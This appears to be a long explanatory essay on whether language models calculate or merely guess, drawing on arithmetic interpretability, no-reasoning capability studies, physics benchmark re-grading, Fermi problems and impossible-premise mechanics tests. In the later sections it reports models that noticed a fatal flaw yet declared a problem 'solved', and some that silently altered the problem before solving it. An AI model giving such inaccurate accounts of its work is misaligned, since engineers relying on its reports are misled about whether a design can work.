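The dials and the rules may not be rival accounts. Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A neuron that favours answers from 150 to 180 could be one piece of a rough size estimate, and a neuron that favours even answers could be one piece of a dial with period 2. Nikankin and colleagues accept that wave-like features contribute but consider them only part of the mechanism. Testing longer numbers would be the best way to tell the accounts apart, but both teams used only numbers that the model reads as a single token (up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B). Nikankin and colleagues add that models which read numbers digit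 by digit might work differently.

Small purpose-built networks can learn something closer to a textbook procedure. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained one to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithms it used. They then copied the trained network into a larger one, which they trained mostly on subtraction, and found that the larger network used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction. The kind of network behind language models can therefore hold a general method for addition, but this result doesn't show whether training on ordinary text produces one.

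### Familiar and unfamiliar formulas

A network that relies on narrow rules should do better where it has had more practice. GPT-4's trouble with an unfamiliar formula, described earlier, fits this. McCoy and colleagues found that, across their whole test, GPT-4 was right 33% of the time on the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula, (9/5)x + 32, and never on (7/5)x + 31. Each formula takes one multiplication and one addition, so a network using a general algorithm should do about equally well on both.

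Their counting experiment supports the same conclusion. GPT-4's accuracy at counting the words in a list correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears on the web (0.84) than with how large the number is (0.70).

This is good evidence against a general algorithm in GPT-4, but weaker evidence against calculation. The wrong answer quoted earlier, 457.6, was only 7% off. A network would make that kind of mistake if its rough estimate worked but its exact calculation did not.

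When McCoy and colleagues repeated the formula test on o1-preview in 2024, the gap had closed. The model scored about the same on both formulas and used almost the same number of tokens for each. However, o1-preview reasons in writing before it answers, so we can't tell from the retest whether the network alone had improved.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* is more informative on that point, because the models had to answer immediately. A program generated random expressions with five to seven operations, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means divide and round down. This one equals 2,034, and it is very unlikely that anyone had written it down before. GPT-4 got 10.5% of such expressions right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 46.8% and Gemini 3 Pro got 53.2%. Guessing plausible numbers would score close to zero.

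These scores make it hard to argue that a language model only ever produces plausible numbers. They don't show how much familiarity still matters, because none of the expressions was familiar. Testing that would require giving a current model McCoy and colleagues' two formulas and asking for an immediate answer.

Memorization can still inflate a score on well-known questions. On several popular sets of competition problems, Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 gave the right answer immediately 80 to 90% of the time and did no better on easy problems than on hard ones. Calculation should fail more often as problems get harder, so Greenblatt concluded that the model had probably seen the answers and compiled a new set from more obscure sources.

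### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The sceptics' best-known experiment on physics mostly concerns a network trained on no text. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took the design of a small language model, with 109 million weights, and trained it on the simulated orbits of 10 million solar systems. Its only task was to predict where each planet would be next. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet had not moved.

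Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses. Newton found a law of force that explains the ellipses and also applies to other problems. To test whether the network had learned such a law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict forces. They first gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the forces in thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions.

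By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense. The search itself was not at fault, because it found Newton's law all five times when the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

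In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the network received the positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the input did not indicate that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had only partly learned the order of the bins. Without an accurate map of positions, it could not measure the distances it needed to calculate the force.

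They then trained small networks of their own on ordinary coordinates. When a network could see the past 100 positions, it encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well; when it could see only 2, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law, because over a short interval the next position follows from the current one and the one before.

The networks that saw 100 positions also made better predictions. Training on prediction therefore didn't favor Newton's law, since fitting an ellipse worked better. Vafa and colleagues' result shows that excellent predictions of one quantity are poor evidence that a network can calculate a related one. It doesn't show that their network was guessing, because fitting an ellipse is also a calculation.

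Liu and colleagues' reply also has a gap. They showed that the force can be read from the network's internal state, but Vafa and colleagues had asked whether a network would apply the law to a new task.

This may not fully apply to chat models, whose training text includes Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues ran a small trial with three of them, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, labelled only "Outcome", and had to fill in the rest. The results were mostly poor. In the published sample prompt, the outcome is about 0.0212 divided by the square of the distance from the sun, so a model that recognized the law could have filled in the list with simple arithmetic. The models could reason in writing, so the trial did not test immediate answers. It also tested whether they could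 discover a law without being told that the outcome was a force, whereas a person asking about a machine will usually name the quantity.

### How much fits into an immediate answer

Multiplying long numbers is much harder than adding short ones, because estimating the answer's size and working out its last digit still leaves the middle digits unknown. For 3,847 × 6,291, the estimate 3,800 × 6,300 gives about 23.9 million, and 7 × 1 gives a final 7. The exact product is 24,201,477. Its fourth digit from the right depends on four products (7 × 6, 4 × 2, 8 × 9 and 3 × 1) plus any carry from the columns to the right. The full multiplication takes 16 one-digit products, and doubling the length of both numbers would quadruple that. The model also has to write the leftmost digits first, and those depend on all the carries.

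Predicting a digit in the middle of a product without written steps is hard to learn as well as hard to do. Training rewards only the right next token, so partial progress is rewarded very little. A network that gets three of the four smaller products needed for the digit right but misses the fourth will usually still predict the wrong digit. Written steps avoid this problem because the model can practise and produce one small product at a time.

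The middle digits rarely matter for a feasibility judgment, since the rough estimate above is only 1% too low. Long chains of operations are a bigger problem, because the network has a limited number of layers. GPT-J used layers 9 to 27 of its 28 for one addition. The larger models in Greenblatt's test evidently fit more operations into their layers, since they got about half of the random expressions right.

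One way to measure the limit is by how long the same questions take people. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, reports such measurements from a 2026 project by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and several partners. The team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks in maths, coding, factual knowledge and other areas, and prevented the models from writing any reasoning before the answer. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against human solving time and found the solving time at which the curve crossed 50%.

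GPT-5.5 immediately gave the right answer to about half of the questions that take a person about three minutes with a calculator, pencil and paper. The question length at which models achieve this success rate has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, it will reach about 7 minutes by 2028.

The team also measured each question's difficulty by how many tokens of reasoning o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve it. By that measure, GPT-5.5's limit was about 1,500 tokens.

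Both figures are rough. Some of the human times were measured, but Claude Opus 4.7 estimated others, and some questions test recall more than calculation. Ward and colleagues still regard the results as a lower bound, because models trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when they have to answer immediately.

Someone who already knew the facts could probably do the solar-roof check in about three minutes. If that check is typical of the benchmark questions, which it may not be, GPT-5.5 would have a 50% chance of getting it right without writing any steps first. That is impressive, but not reliable enough to base a decision on.

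A model can do slightly better if it has more text to read before it answers, even when the text is meaningless. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 got 45% of 907 fairly easy competition problems right when it answered immediately, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were inserted between the problem and the answer. Lorem ipsum worked equally well, and so did repeating the problem five times.

Counting to 300 contains no information about the problem, so the gain almost certainly comes from extra calculation that the network does while it reads the filler. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only picks a plausible number. Greenblatt's results don't establish whether the effect is limited to arithmetic. The effect also varies between models. On the random expressions, GPT-4 gained nothing and filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the problem raised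 it to 68.3%.

Filler lets the network do more calculations at once, but a longer chain of steps requires written reasoning, because each layer can use only the results of the layers before it.

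## Whether written steps amount to calculation

When a model writes down a step, its next forward pass can start from that result instead of from the original question. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied a simple version of this with long arithmetic expressions. In their format, each line does one operation and copies the rest unchanged, however long the expression is. For (2 + 3) × (7 − 4) + 1, a model would write 5 × (7 − 4) + 1, then 5 × 3 + 1, then 15 + 1, then 16.

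Even if all this is true, the steps a model writes may not contribute to its answer, because a model could also learn to write text that only looks like a worked solution.

### What the steps make possible

Theorists treat a forward pass as a circuit. A longer question adds more tokens to process side by side, which makes the circuit wider but not deeper, because the network has a fixed number of layers. The problems such circuits can solve form a class called TC0. A TC0 circuit has fixed depth, and its number of gates can grow only as a fixed power of the input's length. Each gate does something simple, such as checking whether most of its inputs are 1.

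A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can solve only problems in TC0 if it has to answer immediately. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much written steps add. If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, they add very little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow any process that reads its input piece by piece and keeps track of a single state. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length (polynomially), the model can solve exactly the problems in P, those a computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that T written steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit with T gates can.

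Suppose someone keeps rearranging five cups and you have to say where each one ends up. The natural method is to update the arrangement after every move. There is probably no way to do it in a fixed number of rounds for sequences of any length, even with many helpers working at once. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a mathematical version of this task with 60 possible arrangements. Those that wrote down the arrangement after each move answered correctly at every length tested, up to 128 moves. When the researchers erased those steps just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, or 1 in 60. Transformers trained to answer without written steps could handle only short sequences, or somewhat longer ones with more layers.

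Feng and colleagues proved a similar result for their arithmetic expressions. No transformer with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable size can evaluate expressions of every length immediately, but one with five layers can do it by writing out the steps. This is consistent with Greenblatt's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 immediately solved nearly half of a set of random expressions. Those had at most seven operations, and the theorem only implies that any given network will fail once the expressions are long enough.

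Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs assume an idealized version of the attention mechanism, which lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. The impossibility results also assume that certain classes of problems differ. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, although most computer scientists believe it is.

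### The arithmetic of an estimate is within reach

Most feasibility estimates don't need the extra power that written steps provide. Multiplication and division are both in TC0. Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved the result for division as the main theorem of an earlier paper, and their 2014 correction withdraws only part of a corollary. The earlier paper also covers iterated multiplication, which means multiplying a whole list of numbers. A Fermi estimate consists of multiplying and dividing a list of numbers, so theory does not rule out that a network could do all the arithmetic in one pass, even with many factors.

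Some feasibility questions seem to need steps. To find out whether a small heat pump can keep a house warm through a cold week, you might calculate the indoor temperature hour by hour. Each hour's temperature depends on the previous hour's and on whether the thermostat has switched the pump on. This is more like keeping track of shuffled cups than multiplying a list of numbers.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports the same division in ordinary benchmarks, where written steps improve scores only on the tasks it classes as inherently serial. The classification is debatable. For example, it treats ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, as a kind of parity check, the task of working out whether a count is odd or even.

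A proof that some setting of the weights solves a problem doesn't show that training will find that setting. Multiplication, for example, lies in TC0, yet long products are hard to learn without written steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe connecting these results with the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge.

Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic, equations and two standard programming problems, with and without written steps. Without steps, accuracy mostly stayed below 60%. With enough worked examples, the models learned to produce whole solutions and also solved problems longer than those in training. They would be unlikely to solve the longer problems if they had only memorized what a worked solution looks like.

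He et al. tested open reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics. They let each model write out its reasoning, then erased the reasoning and asked for the answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing all the reasoning.

The order of the argument mattered while the model was writing, since each step used the ones before it. Shuffling the sentences after the model had finished did no harm, but by then the text usually contained the answer, and one pass was enough to find it.

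He and colleagues also prove that filler text like Greenblatt's cannot replace written steps on problems that need a long sequence of them. With only filler, a model can do no more on these problems than a shallow circuit could.

The computational view is right that written steps can hold real intermediate results and that these models' answers depend on them. Any particular step may still be wrong.

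### How errors grow

In an exact calculation, one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 steps in a chain are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each step has a 99.9% chance, this rises to about 90%.

A model can reach the higher figure by correcting most of its mistakes, even if it makes just as many. One that starts with 99% accuracy per step and later corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes ends up with 99.9% of steps right. Written reasoning makes this possible because the model can reread its earlier steps. But rereading doesn't guarantee correction, and GPT-4's solutions to the colouring puzzles got worse when it criticized its own work.

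Every factor in a Fermi estimate is approximate, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how far the errors add up or cancel. Multiplying factors adds their errors on a logarithmic scale, where independent errors grow with the square root of their number. Five factors with independent errors, each uncertain by a factor of 2, therefore give a result uncertain by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. If all five are off by a factor of 2 in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 2⁵, or 32.

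The table shows what that means for claims with different margins, assuming the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve. Here "a factor of 2" means one standard deviation, so about two thirds of the guesses are at least that close.

| Margin of the verdict | Chance that independent errors reverse it | If all five factors are off by 2 in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (like the solar commute) | 43% | Reversed |
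| 7.5 (like the solar battery) | 10% | Reversed |
| 100 | Less than 0.2% | Still correct |

With a margin of 1.3, an estimate this rough is barely better than chance. The solar-roof estimate is much more precise, because people know the size of a car roof and the strength of sunlight to within perhaps 20%. Four factors that are each uncertain by a factor of 1.2 give a result uncertain by a factor of 1.44. That is precise enough for the verdict on the battery but does not settle the question about the commute.

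A rough estimate is enough to reject a claim that fails by a factor of 100, provided the model avoids gross errors, such as dropping a factor of 1,000 in a unit conversion or leaving out the most important quantity. Such errors don't follow a bell curve, so the table doesn't cover them.

### The sceptics' earlier evidence

Two papers from Apple are the best-known evidence that written steps imitate reasoning. The 2024 paper introduced GSM-Symbolic, a test that turns school word problems into templates so that researchers can change the names and numbers without changing the solution method. Most models did somewhat worse with new numbers and much worse when the researchers added a clause irrelevant to the answer.

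In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is still 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis, apparently because the numbers in word problems are usually needed for the answer. Irrelevant clauses like this cut accuracy by up to 65% across the models.

This drop in accuracy is a bad sign for feasibility questions, since real proposals are full of irrelevant numbers. But the strongest models of the time lost only a few points when the numbers changed, and far less than the weakest models when the clauses were added. The weakness therefore varied greatly between models, which is hard to reconcile with a limit that applies to all text predictors.

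*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper that Gary Marcus welcomed, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, and giving them the algorithm hardly helped.

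Ordinary error growth would produce some of that collapse. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve 88% of 7-disk puzzles (127 moves), 36% of 10-disk puzzles (1,023 moves) and under 2% of 12-disk puzzles (4,095 moves). The model is equally accurate at every move, but on a graph these results look like a sudden loss of ability.

Critics also found that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them. Listing every move for a large tower could require more text than a model could write, and models did better when they could write a short program to print the moves.

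The replies don't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles that took 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that took 11. If the failures came from errors building up over many moves, the longer puzzle should have been harder. The Tower of Hanoi is much more common in textbooks than large river-crossing puzzles, so the result fits the sceptical expectation that models do better on familiar problems. However, these models date from early 2025, and much newer ones have since taken harder tests.

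### Re-grading the physics benchmarks

Physics problems are closer to feasibility checks than puzzles are, because the solver has to choose the right relations as well as apply them. On several leading tests, even the best models of 2026 seemed to fail more than half of the questions. In September 2026, Ansari, Sun and colleagues, a group of physicists mostly at Yale, reported in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that faults in the tests largely explained the low scores. They had researchers check the answers marked wrong in their own subfields.

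The study used six benchmarks. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics contain mostly textbook, exam and olympiad-style problems. The physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics), CMT-Benchmark and CritPt contain original questions written by specialists. All the questions were text-only and had a definite final answer. The main models were GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For every benchmark except CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the reviewers looked only at questions where the original grading had rejected every GPT-5.6-Sol attempt. There were 250 of these among 502 questions. The reviewers attributed 143 of the failures (57%) to a faulty question or official answer, 95 (38%) to the grading and 12 (5%) to the model.

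Many of the grading errors were trivial. In one, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the official answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading program compared the form of the expressions and gave no credit. One faulty question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or a speed. Another had an official answer of −√2 instead of 2 − √2 because its author had made an arithmetic mistake at the end of a correct derivation.

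The reviewers examined questions from CMT-Benchmark and CritPt whether or not the model seemed to have failed them, and repaired the faulty ones where they could. They found 51 faulty questions and 7 model errors. The official answers to CritPt are secret, so the physicists solved its problems themselves.

The researchers then reran the models on the remaining questions. The scores below are averages over four attempts, except for the original CritPt scores, which come from Artificial Analysis and are averages over five.

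| Benchmark | Questions before → after | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench (no tools) | 100 → 87 | 39.5% → 87.6% | 26.5% → 90.2% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics (no tools) | 100 → 74 | 7.5% → 84.8% | 13.0% → 94.6% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| UGPhysics (no tools) | 100 → 82 | 78.3% → 87.8% | 83.0% → 92.1% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| HLE-Physics (tools except for Gemini) | 202 → 116 | 47.0% → 75.7% | 47.3% → 78.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
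| CMT-Benchmark (tools except for Gemini) | 50 → 49 | 53.5% → 85.2% | 61.0% → 87.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt (tools except for Gemini) | 70 → 54 | 28.6% → 78.2% | 32.3% → 87.5% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

On the first three benchmarks, every model used written reasoning alone, without external tools, and still scored between 85% and 95% after correction. If a typical solution takes 20 steps and all of them must be right, a score of 90% requires about 99.5% reliability per step, after any corrections the model makes along the way. It is very hard to see how a system that only produced plausible-looking steps could be that reliable.

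The models may have remembered some solutions instead of calculating them, because these three benchmarks draw on public material that may have been in their training data. They are less likely to have seen solutions to the specialists' questions, but GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 had tools when they answered those.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools on any test, so its results on the specialists' questions are the clearest evidence on unaided physics reasoning. It scored 55% on corrected CritPt and solved 69% of the problems at least once in four attempts. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, scored 28%, also without tools. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 88% with tools, but it differs from Gemini in other ways too, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the tools helped. A better way to measure that is to test one model with and without code, as Zhu and colleagues did on CritPt.

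The corrected scores may be somewhat generous. Faulty questions were removed from the first four benchmarks, but the reviewers looked for faults only where GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. HLE-Physics went from 202 questions to 116 this way. GPT-5.6-Sol had already answered 104 of those 116 correctly at least once, so it was almost certain to score highly on them.

The results from the tests without tools are more reliable. Even if every excluded question counted as a failure, the three models would score between about 63% and 79% on PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. That scoring is certainly too harsh, since some of the excluded questions have no answer.

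The reviewers' judgments were also less clear-cut than the totals make them look. When two people reviewed the same case, they disagreed 29% of the time, and a third person decided. Most of the 56 disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grading, and only 22 involved the possibility that the model was wrong. On these four benchmarks, the reviewers also saw an AI's preliminary assessment, which may have influenced them in the model's favour.

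Anthropic had its own experts correct CritPt and got a similar result, with Fable 5.1 scoring 88.4% on the corrected version. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83% on the 56 CritPt problems the physicists reviewed, even before they repaired any, so most of the improvement came from the grading. The low CritPt scores quoted at the start, including the 35.7% that Artificial Analysis lists for Fable 5.2, probably understate what the models can do.

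### The errors that remain

Ansari and colleagues also looked at 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol still got wrong on at least three of four attempts. Most of the recurring failures they describe are not arithmetic errors.

The model sometimes answered a slightly different question. One problem required the sum of three numbers. The model correctly found the numbers to be 48, 16 and 128, but in all four attempts it added their reciprocals instead. In another problem, it used a wavelength that it had been told to leave out. This resembles the mistake with the small kiwis, so the weakness that GSM-Symbolic exposed has not entirely disappeared.

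In other cases the model overlooked a possibility that the question allowed. For example, it accepted the claim that a class of materials was superconducting, although the question included the case in which electrons can't move between atoms.

The failure that matters most for feasibility is using a valid result outside its scope. In one problem, a projectile explodes in flight. The fragments' centre of mass keeps following the original path while they are all in the air, and in every attempt the model used this fact to work out where the fragments would land. But fragments can land at different times, so their landing points do not give the centre of mass at any one moment. In three attempts at a different problem, the model copied a minus sign from a published paper's calculation of a related quantity.

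A feasibility check can be wrong even when every line of the calculation is correct, because the model may have chosen a formula that doesn't apply. For example, Carnot's limit on efficiency applies to heat engines, and a model that applied it to a fuel cell could reject a design that works. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal this mistake.

### Accuracy on Fermi problems

In published results, models score much worse on Fermi problems, where they have to supply the numbers themselves, than on the physics benchmarks, which provide most of them.

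In *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on realFP, Kalyan and colleagues' collection of real Fermi problems. An exact answer scores 1, and an answer loses a third of a point for every factor of 10 by which it is off. The best result was GPT-4's 0.5, equivalent to being wrong by a factor of 32. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 on clearly worded questions about standard quantities and 0.35 on the rest.

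*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* gives November 2026 figures for 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion weights. Depending on the model, a single answer was within a factor of about 3 of the truth on 12% to 34% of the realFP questions, and off by a factor of more than 100 on 30% to 63%. The models did somewhat better on questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition.

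Errors that large would reverse many feasibility verdicts. However, the study doesn't show how well a leading model would do, because it left out closed models and reasoning models and switched off extended reasoning in the models it tested. The physics scores suggest that a current model using extended reasoning would do considerably better, but physics problems don't test whether it can supply the inputs itself.

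All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at about two million. On this trend, typical estimates for a true answer of 10¹² are too low by a factor of between 16 and more than 500. The sceptical view predicts roughly this drift towards familiar values. But people's judgments of magnitude also drift towards the middle of a range, and anyone unsure of a number has some reason to guess closer to typical values. The trend also explains only about a sixth of the variation in the errors a model repeats on a given question.

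Asking a model the same question again doesn't help much, because it tends to repeat its error. The researchers combined 30 answers from the same model, and the typical error fell by only 1.7%. It would have fallen by at least 74% if the individual errors had been independent and equally likely to go in either direction. When copies of a model discussed their answers, they came to agree almost completely but were hardly any more accurate. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Agreement among several answers is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right. A model's own error range is not much more reliable. Epstein and colleagues found that ranges meant to contain the truth 99% of the time did so only about 65% of the time.

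In one experiment, each model listed the factors needed for an estimate, and a program multiplied them. The share of answers that were off by more than a factor of 100 rose to 67%, from 52% when the models estimated the answers themselves. The errors came mainly from the models choosing the wrong factors or giving them the wrong values, rather than from faulty multiplication.

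## Whether solving physics problems carries over to judging feasibility

A physics problem usually names the quantities that matter, supplies most of the numbers and has an answer. A feasibility question often does none of these things. It may leave out the quantity that determines feasibility, or describe something that can't exist.

An exam version of the solar-roof question would give the area, the strength of the sun and the hours, and ask for the energy. A car owner just asks whether the roof can refill the battery, so the model has to work out that it should calculate the energy from sunlight. The owner might also ask: "My roof panels add 60 kWh on a sunny day. How far can I drive on that?" Dividing by 0.17 kWh per kilometre correctly gives 353 km, but the roof can collect only about 10 kWh, so a good reply would reject the 60 kWh figure.

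Physics benchmarks mostly contain exam-style questions. Ansari and colleagues found, after dealing with faulty questions and grading errors, that the best models answer most of these correctly. But when every question has an answer, a model can score well without checking whether the situation described is possible.

### Mechanics problems with an impossible premise

Giving a model possible and impossible versions of the same kind of problem can separate the two skills. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 such pairs in engineering mechanics. The impossible version changes one number or statement so that, for example, the load is heavier than the beam can carry or a disk spins faster than its bursting speed. Two independent solvers confirmed that each altered situation is impossible.

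Fourteen models answered without tools and ended each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". The prompt included no warning that a problem might be flawed.

In one pair of problems, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. Most of the load sits near the right end, so the left end lifts by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows that the left end moved down 2.84 mm. GPT-6 Astra replied that the gauge reading contradicts the mechanics and that it could not solve the problem. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the same contradiction but ignored the reading, solved the rest and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down, and Claude Haiku 4.5 based its whole calculation on the reading.

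The table compares rejection of the impossible versions with accuracy on 25 separate, solvable problems of the same five types.

| Model | Solvable problems solved (of 25) | Impossible problems rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 |

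Models that were better at solving physics problems tended to reject more impossible ones (the rank correlation across all 14 models was 0.70), so the skill carries over to some extent, though the connection is loose. For example, Opus 4.8 solved more problems than GPT-5.5 but rejected a quarter as many impossible ones.

Thirteen of the 14 models rarely rejected a solvable problem, and they named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections, so those that rejected many problems were not just being cautious. The exception, the open model gpt-oss-120b, rejected 14 solvable problems and 10 impossible ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

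In many of the misses, the model had noticed the flaw. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together accepted 12 of 90 impossible problems, and all 12 replies mentioned what was wrong. In 11 of them, the model changed the problem into a possible one without drawing attention to the change, then solved that. An engineer would have to read the whole reply, not just the final number, to see this. Older models made worse mistakes. On 14 of the 30 impossible problems, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

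The wording of the status also made a large difference. When Yang and Wang offered "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, rejections rose from 9 to 30 for Opus 4.8 and from 12 to 30 for Opus 5. The change also reduced the number of possible versions that Opus 4.8 solved, from 24 of 30 to 19.

Opus 5's starting score of 12 rejections was unexpectedly low, because it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same problems in three earlier runs with the same prompt. Either the model behind the service had changed or its behaviour varies a lot from day to day. In both cases, a single rejection score is a poor guide to how such a model will respond a week later.

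### Calculating a limit without applying it

A model could fail to recognize an impossible load because it gets the limit wrong. Yang and Wang tested this in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026). They set beam loads and disk speeds at known distances from the limit, and also asked 12 models for the limits in separate questions.

One problem involved a steel beam that collapses when its loads reach 1.701 times their basic values. The task was to find the bending moment remaining at a support after the loads were raised to 2.211 times those values and then removed. That is 30% above the collapse load, so the beam would have collapsed and there would be no remaining moment to find. Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the collapse load, but still gave the moment for a beam at the point of collapse and reported "solved".

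Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams, Opus 4.8 rejected none and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 2, though all three solved at least 19 of the 20 possible beams. Poor arithmetic can't explain these failures, because no model's median error on the limits was above 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% overload.

The problem text was partly at fault because it did not say how strong the beam is where two different sections meet. Standard theory uses the strength of the weaker section, but using that of the stronger one makes 14 of the 20 impossible beams possible. Even when the researchers stated the rule and said the data were exact, Opus 5 accepted 15 of the 20, though it wrote in 13 of those replies that the load was too high.

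The most useful result for feasibility came from asking only whether a beam could reach a stated load or a disk a stated speed. The researchers made 80 new designs for this test, half of them impossible. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the possible ones. When asked for a full set of results, it had accepted 21 of the same 40 impossible designs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, tested only on the beams, also made no mistakes on the simpler question.

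So it's worth asking a model whether a design can work before asking for its dimensions or stresses. But these questions named the quantity to check, which real feasibility questions often leave out.

It is unclear why a model would calculate a limit and then ignore it. Opus 5 rejected 18 of 20 impossible beams when the problem included three additional quantities with valid answers, compared with 14 without them. This is evidence against the suggestion that a model accepts an impossible problem so that it can still answer the valid parts.

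Another suggested explanation is that training and tests reward answers and give nothing for declining. When a prompt offered one point for a right answer, minus nine for a wrong one and zero for "cannot solve", Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, without rejecting any possible ones. This result fits the explanation, but the same prompt made Haiku 5.5 reject 16 of 20 possible beams. Giving Opus 5 a Python tool made no detectable difference. In 22 of the 28 impossible problems it accepted with the tool, its own code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

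The newest models hardly have this weakness. In the main tests, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems and GPT-6 Astra rejected 69, including some only 0.01% beyond the limit. None of the three rejected a possible problem. This is a big change from the reasoning models that Kambhampati's group tested in 2024 and 2025, which confidently proposed plans for puzzles with no solution. But the tests covered only two kinds of structure, each with a single limit that the models can calculate.

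### Experiments with one fatal fault

*PHYSDOX* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find an impossible detail among many sensible ones, as they would have to in a real proposal. Its main set has 683 descriptions of experiments that measure signals from the body, such as muscle activity, brain waves or a heartbeat picked up by radar. Experts labelled 232 valid and 377 fatally flawed. The other 74 have a minor issue, meaning the experiment would work but is poorly designed.

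A typical fault is choosing too low a sampling rate. Suppose a muscle signal contains frequencies up to 500 Hz, and a model recommends recording 500 samples per second to save power. Recording a frequency requires more than two samples per cycle, so this signal needs over 1,000 samples per second. At 500 samples per second, a 400 Hz component produces the same samples as a 100 Hz component, and no later processing can tell them apart.

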